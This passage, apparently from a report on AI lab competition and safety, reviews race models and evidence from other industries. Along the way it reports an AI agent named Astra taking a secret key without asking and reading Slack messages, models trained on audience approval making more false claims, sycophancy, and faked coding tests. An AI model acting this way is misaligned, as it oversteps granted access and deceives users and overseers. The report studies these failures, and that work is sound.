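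Customers learned of the testers' doubts only when OpenAI published its account a week later, so the doubts were also private information, like what Akerlof's car owners know about their cars. The account doesn't mention a competitor's release or a deadline, so it is better evidence that user approval can mislead a lab than that competition hurried OpenAI. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

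### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train a model directly on an audience's approval. They used two small open models, Llama and Qwen, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on the versions and chose one.

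El and Zou then trained the model either to imitate the version that the majority preferred, or to do that and also predict the audience's comments. They compared it with an untrained copy on 1,024 new items in each task. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models misbehaved more even though they were instructed to be truthful.

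These figures need some unpacking. The gains are percentage points above an even split of wins, so "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests. The sales and election figures also pair results from different training runs. The 6.3% comes from a Llama model trained by imitation alone, which misrepresented products only 5.7% more often, while the 14.0% comes from the Llama model that also learned from comments. The election gain is Llama's, but the increases in disinformation and populism set beside it are Qwen's. The results for the models that learned from comments can be compared directly:

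| Task and model | Contests won | False claims before training | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False claims usually became more common, but from a low base, and the increase didn't track success very closely. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won no more than a handful of extra contests, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. It therefore seems that models tend to misbehave more as they win more, but that this isn't inevitable.

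The simulated audience also makes dishonesty unusually safe. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no such material. A real customer who found that the case wasn't silicone could return it and leave a bad review, but the simulated customers saw only the pitches. El and Zou also tested whether the pitches persuaded real people, and participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, the participants didn't buy the products or find out which claims were false.

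The experiment is thus a fair model only of markets where buyers never learn the truth. It also contains no competing labs. "Competition" here means that one of two messages wins, and a lab without rivals could train a model the same way if its customers wanted persuasive advertising.

### Failures that customers can punish

Customers are most likely to punish a lab for a failure that hurts them, happens often and obviously comes from the model, such as faked coding tests. Extreme flattery also became obvious, but only after many people had encountered it repeatedly.

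Customers have less reason to complain when an agent oversteps its authority but finishes the job. In one of OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user would have got the help and might never have checked how Astra did it. People who judge agents by finished tasks may even prefer one that oversteps in this way, until it does damage.

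If the harm falls on outsiders, the customer may profit from it. A shop that uses AI to write its advertisements gains from a false claim about silicone cases, at least until buyers return them. Competition between shops could then increase demand for models that mislead people. The people misled would have to push back through returns, lawsuits or regulators, because the lab's customers have little reason to.

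Whether customers notice rare failures depends largely on whether anyone pools and publishes the evidence. Tools such as Petri now let customers roughly compare how often different companies' models deceive users, which was difficult before, and a lab with a bad score may lose business. The fourth premise weakens with each failure that someone learns to measure in a way buyers trust.

Competitive pressure to skip the work remains strong when a goal would go wrong only under conditions nobody has thought to test. Customers have no bad experience to report, and auditors have no score to compare. A lab that spent three more months looking for such failures and found none could tell customers only that it had looked. A large customer might pay extra for that, but would have trouble judging whether the search was any good.

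## What models of an AI race predict

The third premise of the crowding-out argument is that the harm prevented by more testing would fall mostly on other people, and the fifth is that a lab that loses time also loses business to its rivals. Several researchers have built versions of both premises into mathematical models of an AI race. These models can show how much labs would cut back on safety if both premises were true, and which other assumptions the answer depends on, but they can't establish that either premise is true.

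### When safety slows a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later papers still cite. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works safely.

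Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity is roughly the share of the value of success that it loses if a rival succeeds first, so it corresponds to the fifth premise.

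Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, and its expected payoff is then about $s - \Delta$. If it accepts second place it expects $s(1-e)$, because the leader's AI works with probability $s$ and a rival's success is worth $1 - e$. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

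$$s - \Delta \le s(1-e), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing the race. That level is its lead divided by the enmity, $\Delta/e$, or total safety if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The runner-up's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes the leader (0.4 − 0.2) or not (0.4 × 0.5). If the lead shrank to 0.1, the risk would rise to 80%. If the enmity fell to 0.25 instead, the risk would fall to 20%.

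The leader accepts a 60% risk of disaster, even though it would then lose everything it hopes to win. Competition can therefore reduce safety even when a lab would suffer from its own mistakes, as in the earlier worked example. The strong claim that labs do almost no safety work holds in this model only when the leading teams are almost level.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team without rivals would choose total safety, because the only drawback of safety is falling behind in the race. The model therefore assumes that competition causes all neglect of safety. It leaves out Jan Leike's point that delay costs even a monopolist money.

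### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about each other. They assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | $\mu = 0.5$ | $\mu = 2$ |
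|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 23% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. Suppose two teams know nothing and $\mu$ is 2. If one of them gives up a small amount of safety $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/2$. Winning is worth at most 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains at most $\varepsilon/4$. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of $\varepsilon/2$. This loss is larger than the gain, so neither team has a reason to cut safety at all.

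When the teams know each other's capabilities, some find that they are almost level. A small cut in safety is then enough to decide the race, so each has to match the other's cuts. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, because it is probably behind.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With full information and $\mu$ at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 0.17 to 0.08 and raises the risk from 67% to 83%. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. In that case, a winner that takes risks must be a weak team, which can happen only if every team is weak, and that becomes less likely as teams are added.

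### Racing when success is worth less than nothing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's expected payoff is never below zero. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when reaching it has a negative expected value. AGI here means AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of that total to speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

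Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size, the number of firms above which the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI, allowing for the risk, turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above that number. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

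A much simpler example than theirs, with invented figures, shows the logic. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to its rivals, while a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion. The chance of catastrophe is 40% whichever firm builds AGI.

| | Expected result for one firm |
|---|---|
| It builds AGI first | 0.6 × $100bn − 0.4 × $200bn = −$20bn |
| A rival builds AGI first | −0.4 × $200bn = −$80bn |
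| Nobody builds AGI | $0 |

A lone firm would stop, because the expected loss of $80 billion from a catastrophe exceeds the expected gain of $60 billion. A firm that is certain a rival will build AGI faces the same expected loss either way, so it is $60 billion better off building it first. With these payoffs, building AGI has a positive expected value only if the chance of catastrophe is below one-third. If each additional firm raises that chance, at some number of firms it passes one-third, and they all race to build AGI even though they would be better off if none of them did.

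Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the same cancellation to argue that a bigger catastrophe won't deter firms once a race is under way. In the example, raising the loss from a catastrophe from $200 billion to $2 trillion would leave the advantage of being first at $60 billion. But the loss cancels only if the rival will keep racing whatever the firm does, and Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. If one firm's restraint led the other to hold back too, or made a catastrophe less likely in some other way, the size of the loss would matter.

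In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, as UChicago Harris describes it, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Announcing good intentions wouldn't be enough, since rivals would expect the firm to speed up again.

In this model, more money and computing power per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe also depends on the number of firms. They reduce the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and increase it when there are more. A rich lab with few competitors may put some of its extra computing power into safety, whereas in a crowded market the extra power would do more for speed. The model therefore implies that the large sums investors have put into frontier labs are dangerous only if enough labs receive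 them.

### When two firms would rather pace

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and can't change it after seeing what a rival does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any time, to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. When the more advanced firm's capability is above this threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the rate of disasters (the hazard) may grow with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

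Until then, a firm's profits grow as its own capability improves and shrink as its rival's does. At full speed, the firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of $\beta$. Since $\alpha$ is larger, both firms earn more if both advance. They discount future profits at a rate $r$. Pacing here means that both firms advance at speed $g$, which keeps them exactly on the threshold.

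Suppose both firms start on the threshold with profits of 1 per unit of time. If they pace, profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ without any risk, and each firm's future is worth

$$P = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\, e^{g(\alpha-\beta)t}\,dt = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

If they race, profits grow faster, at the rate $\alpha-\beta$, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger by an effective hazard $\lambda$, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same to the firms as the changing hazard they actually face. Racing is then worth

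$$R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}.$$

Pacing pays at least as much as racing if the denominator of $P$ is no larger than that of $R$:

$$r - g(\alpha-\beta) \le r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth both firms get from racing. They do better by pacing when the hazard is at least that large.

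In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 0.5$, so the hazard has to be at least 0.5 (the unit of time is arbitrary). They set it at 0.9, which makes pacing worth 0.4 to each firm and racing 0.345.

Even so, both firms may race. A firm whose rival is going to race regardless gives up more by slowing down, because its own profits grow more slowly while the rival's progress still eats into them. It loses growth of $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 1 in the example, to escape a hazard of 0.9. The two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes as follows:

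| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle range, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other, much as in the stag hunt that Joe Carlsmith described. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that has a small lead, slows down until its rival catches up, and then races. If the rival never slows, this strategy earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start.

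Even a leader otherwise willing to pace prefers to keep racing if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of slow growth with the danger still present. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to sustain before capabilities far exceed what the labs know how to make safe.

### How much danger it takes

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace give up less growth. The quicker repairs described earlier could therefore make restraint more attractive, at least if labs can find failures as well as fix them. But they wouldn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

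This condition is hard to meet in practice. If racing would indefinitely make both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing would, pacing is more profitable only if the effective hazard is above about 10% a year. That hazard includes only disasters that permanently end both firms' profits, and most failures of learned goals would do the companies much less damage.

The same calculation applies to smaller failures. If each incident permanently cost both firms a share $\delta$ of their profits, expected profits would shrink at the rate $\delta\lambda$, so the condition for pacing would become $\delta\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Incidents that cost 5% of profits would have to happen 20 times as often as disasters that cost all of them to give firms the same incentive to pace. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about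 losses to the rest of society. The third premise, that firms mostly don't have to care about those losses, therefore matters more here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Progress that rivals can't see

So far each firm sees its rival's capability at once. In reality labs have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag $L$ between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that the rival learns of the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that has promised to pace can now race unnoticed for a time $L$ and build up a lead of $(1-g)L$. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but it can't catch up because both firms are then moving at full speed.

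A longer lag makes cheating more profitable, and the longest lag at which pacing still holds depends on the hazard. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold and the other figures are those of the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.04 at a hazard of 0.55. When the hazard is above 1, pacing holds at any lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that gets away with it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag.

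This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that teams are safer when they know less. In their model, a team chooses its level of safety only once, so learning that the race is close just gives it a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, so each knows that speeding up will provoke its rival to do the same, which removes much of the advantage. Labs do observe each other and adjust, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but for it to apply they would have to respond to a rival's restraint as well as to its releases. Laboratory experiments with human players offer some evidence on this.

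### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Fudenberg and Koh's figures only illustrate the mathematics. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the effect of competition in months and percentages. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gives a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The labs' safety research makes all their later models less dangerous, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared, but also stays there longer.

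A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three labs have at stake. The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much hazard another month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Waiting a month lowers a racing lab's expected payoff by 2.75%: 0.25% because the payoff comes later, and 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win the prize. A delay by one lab removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. The lab ignores the protection its delay gives the other two, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A month's delay across the industry would therefore have to remove 3 × 2.75% = 8.25% of hazard before any racing lab chose to wait.

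In general, with $N$ labs, a monthly discount rate $r$, a prize that makes up a share $\pi$ of the industry's value and a sensitivity $\kappa$ of the odds to each month's head start, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the hazard it would remove industry-wide, $V$, satisfies

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

A common rule that slowed every lab equally would leave their odds unchanged and count all of the hazard. Under such a rule, a month is worth waiting if $V \ge r$, which is only 0.25%. Gan calculates what the labs would do in each case, and what they would do without either the contest for the prize or the hazard externality:

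| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. How much of that reduction comes from removing the contest, the fifth premise, depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the total. If the hazard externality goes first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that acts on only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to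 everything it gains from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65%.

That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. So on Gan's figures, the contest for the prize matters more than the hazard externality when the danger is very high, but less when it is lower.

### How far Gan's figures rest on assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose the value of a head start that would make them do so. The model therefore estimates how much longer the labs would take under a common rule if they did race as fast as assumed. It doesn't show that competition is strong enough to produce an 18-month race.

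The 69-month result also depends heavily on what Gan assumes about the cost of waiting. Gan leaves income from customers during the takeoff period out of the labs' payoffs, so labs under a common rule lose only the 3% annual discount by waiting. By the same formula, a lab without rivals would also need to remove only 0.25% of hazard a month and would also take 69 months. A real monopolist with investors to repay would find a delay of several years much more expensive, so the gap between 18 and 69 months probably overstates the effect of rivalry.

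The results depend a lot on other inputs. If a head start mattered half as much, racing labs would take 29 months and face a 49% risk. If the takeoff period at full speed lasted 36 months, a common rule would stretch it to 84. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no value of a head start would make the labs choose the assumed pace. If the labs learned nothing from safety research that helped with later models, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so even a common rule wouldn't slow them.

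In one model, racing labs respond to better safety research by speeding up, which cancels some of its benefit. If the research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once the labs sped up. Fudenberg and Koh, however, found that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, so it isn't clear whether more efficient methods for making learned goals generalise would slow the labs or encourage them to go faster.

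Restraint by one lab also helps less in Gan's model than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account might suggest. If one lab alone adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two still use 35% of their computing power for research, down from 50%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that sets no limit on speed.

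Sharing capability findings would work much better. If every lab published them immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have as much reason to slow down as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave out private research, and that they would also help foreign rivals.

### When fear of disaster restrains a firm

In most of these models, adding competitors increases the danger. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The models differ on whether a greater risk of disaster makes firms more careful, and much of that difference depends on whether a firm can reduce the danger to itself by holding back.

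In Tan's model, a lab can't lower the danger by pausing, because its rival will continue and create the same danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so the leader can lower it by pausing, at least until the rival catches up. *Racing to the Precipice* counts only the winner's AI as dangerous. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes instead that a loser's misaligned AI can also cause a catastrophe. Under that assumption, pausing can be the only stable choice for both developers when the risk is high enough. On a similar basis, Katja Grace argues that safety work is worthwhile when it also makes an opponent's AI safer.

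*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a choice closer to the one labs face before an ordinary release. Each of two firms can release its product now or test it for another period, and can withdraw it if it turns out to be unsafe. Releasing early wins customers, but the two products may share the same faults, so a firm that waits can also learn from its rival's mistakes.

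When the product is fairly likely to be safe, both firms may release it too early. At a higher risk, each may wait in the hope that the other will go first, and they then release less than they would if they were maximising their joint profits. At a still higher risk, they wait whether or not they compete. Competition can therefore make a lab wait longer, but only because it hopes a rival will test the product on the public first.

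### The lab without rivals, again

A lone team is perfectly safe in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and Gan's assumptions make a lone lab extremely patient, so both models favour the weak form of the claim. Fudenberg and Koh don't model a lone firm, but their comparison of pacing and racing also applies to one if the hazard is constant above the threshold.

If a lone firm's profits would also grow at the rate $\alpha$ when it raced, it would prefer racing at any hazard below $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 1 in the example. But part of that growth may come from taking a rival's customers, in which case a lone firm's profits would grow only at $\alpha - \beta$ and it would prefer racing at any hazard below 0.5. In both cases a lone firm would race wherever two firms can only race, so removing the rival would change nothing there. Between 0.5 and 1, a lone firm would race if its profits grew at $\alpha$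 and pace if they grew at $\alpha - \beta$. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that trusted each other would pace.

Much of the predicted effect of competition thus depends on how much a lone lab would lose by waiting. In models where it would lose almost nothing, the predicted harm from adding rivals is enormous.

### If some safety work improves the product

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't do safety work because the threshold rises by itself. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, except when testing other values. Their results therefore concern how much time labs leave for making goals generalise safely, not how much effort labs put into it. The other two models let firms choose their level of safety, but any increase slows them down.

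But some goal-generalisation work also improves the product, and a small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the cost of safety work pays for itself, so that a team's score is $c - 0.5s$. With a lead of 0.2, the runner-up now has to go 0.4 below the leader's safety to overtake it, instead of 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5, overtaking doesn't pay as long as

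$$s - 0.4 \le 0.5s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le 0.8.$$

The risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%, while the rivals and the prize stay the same. If the safety work put the leader at no net disadvantage, the leader would choose total safety.

This still treats safety as a single quantity, so it can't distinguish between all safety work recovering half its cost and only half the work recovering its full cost. To predict whether labs would neglect the search for rare failures in particular, a model would need to include at least two kinds of safety work and customers who can see only one of them.

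## Evidence from experiments and other industries

Researchers have put volunteers into an artificial race to test whether real people trade safety for speed, as the race models assume. Others have studied the recorded results of biologists, drug regulators and hospitals working under competition or deadlines. None of these groups is much like an AI lab, but the biologists include a comparison group with little reason to race, which the AI industry lacks.

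### Volunteers in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and had them play in pairs, as two companies developing the same technology. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, and tied players split it.

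Choosing Unsafe put only the player who chose it at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 0.6 × 6/9 = 40% chance of a setback.

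Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Players did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10%, so the danger did affect their choices, but the researchers added that version after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

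They then used regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to look for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, and likewise for Safe. In a simple regression, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. If this is right, people respond to a rival's restraint as well as to its speed, which is a condition for pacing to hold in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

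The effect of falling behind is less certain than the study's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. The p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong) was 0.048 in one version of the regression and 0.113 in another, where the usual threshold is below 0.05. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the published coefficients add up to the opposite result, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

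All these patterns are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after collecting the data. Someone who tests 20 unrelated patterns in pure noise has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05. The response to the rival's last move is too strong in the main regressions to dismiss for this reason alone. But it shrinks by more than half, and its p-value rises to 0.057, in an analysis that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. This adjustment matters because two reckless players who happen to meet can look as if they are copying each other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the pattern as cause and effect. It is a good hypothesis for a new experiment, but on its own it is weak evidence about how companies behave.

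The experiment also can't show whether competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. The unsafe option paid better in each round even without counting the prize, so people playing alone might have often chosen it too.

### Racing to publish protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) come closer to comparing people who race with people who don't. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the second team is nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, and its paper gets 21% fewer citations.

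Biologists deposit protein structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records when a team collected its data, when it submitted the finished structure, and measures of the structure's quality. One measure is resolution, which works much like the resolution of a photograph. Hill and Stein combined three such measures into an index for 20,434 proteins, using the first released structure of each.

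The researchers expected important proteins to attract more teams, so that each team would have to hurry. They measured importance by predicting each structure's citations from facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it, so that a project's outcome would not distort the measure. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams than those at the 10th. Biologists finished the structures of these high-ranked proteins two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality (a standard deviation measures how much structures typically differ).

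The quality gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to work out. Allowing for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about 10%. Nor did the gap arise just because careless scientists chose promising proteins, since the same scientist's work tended to be worse on promising proteins than on obscure ones.

The best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they had much less to gain from being first. If promising proteins are harder, they should be harder for these groups too. Hill and Stein therefore measured how time and quality changed between unpromising and promising proteins in each group, and subtracted one change from the other. Their estimates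 work out as follows:

| Change from unpromising to promising proteins | Ordinary labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from data to finished structure | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

The structural-genomics groups, which had less reason to race, took longer over promising proteins, while ordinary labs hurried. Both groups did lower-quality work on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, but quality fell much further in the ordinary labs, and Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.39 to competition. The fall of 0.26 in the structural-genomics groups could mean that promising proteins are harder, or that these groups still cared somewhat about being first. On unpromising proteins, where there was little to race for, the two groups produced work of similar quality.

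This comparison assumes that any extra difficulty affected both groups equally, which may not be true because the structural-genomics groups mostly took on simpler and less studied proteins. In a more direct test, structures that turned out to have been in a race took about five months less, but their quality was hardly any lower. Hill and Stein explain this by noting that scientists react to the rivals they fear, who may not exist, while the database shows only the races that reached a late stage. They tried to get around this problem by comparing human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical value, with other proteins. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein estimated that this much extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered its quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate is valid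 only if human proteins differ in quality only because of competition. Hill and Stein checked that human proteins aren't more complex, but they couldn't rule out every other difference.

They also ran a randomised experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that a rival team was probably working on it and others that there was probably no rival. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, while the others said 17. Those with a likely rival also scored 3.4% lower when asked which of six checks they would do before submitting, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their code. Their scores were 5% to 10% lower for repeating the main experiments or running extra ones.

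The time fell by a third while the checks hardly changed, perhaps partly because people don't like to admit to skipping checks. But a list of checks also doesn't show how thoroughly someone does each one, so six months of careful work can be lost without any check being dropped from the list. A lab could cut back its search for wrong goals in the same way and still mark every planned test as done.

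Hill and Stein repeated the survey in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and received 8,237 replies. Researchers in every field said they would finish sooner if they had a rival, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. But only about 8% of those contacted replied, and they described what they would do in an imaginary situation.

Other scientists later improved many of the rushed structures. Hill and Stein calculate that these improved versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap between the original structures and what structural-genomics groups would have produced. The improvements were expensive because a better structure usually requires a new protein crystal and a new experiment. At $120,000 per structure, they have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A team that fixes a model after release may likewise have to repeat the training,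 while people continue to use the faulty version.

These structures came with public quality scores, so users could judge how good they were. Biologists still rushed, because most of the reward went to whoever finished first. Better tests of AI models might therefore not stop labs from cutting short their search for failures if customers and investors mainly reward the earliest release.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

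Evidence from drug regulation is more about deadlines than competition. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in return for quicker decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. In a study published in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, Zucker and Avorn looked at drugs approved between 1993 and 2005 to see whether those approved just before a deadline turned out to be more dangerous.

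They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label, or left the market. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures, which appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*:

| Share with a severe safety problem | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
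|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures | 15% | 5% |

The corrected comparison covers 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 226 others, so the percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs respectively. With so few cases, a handful of corrections cut the apparent risk of a deadline approval from nearly five times the normal rate to three times. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing "a whole bunch" as well.

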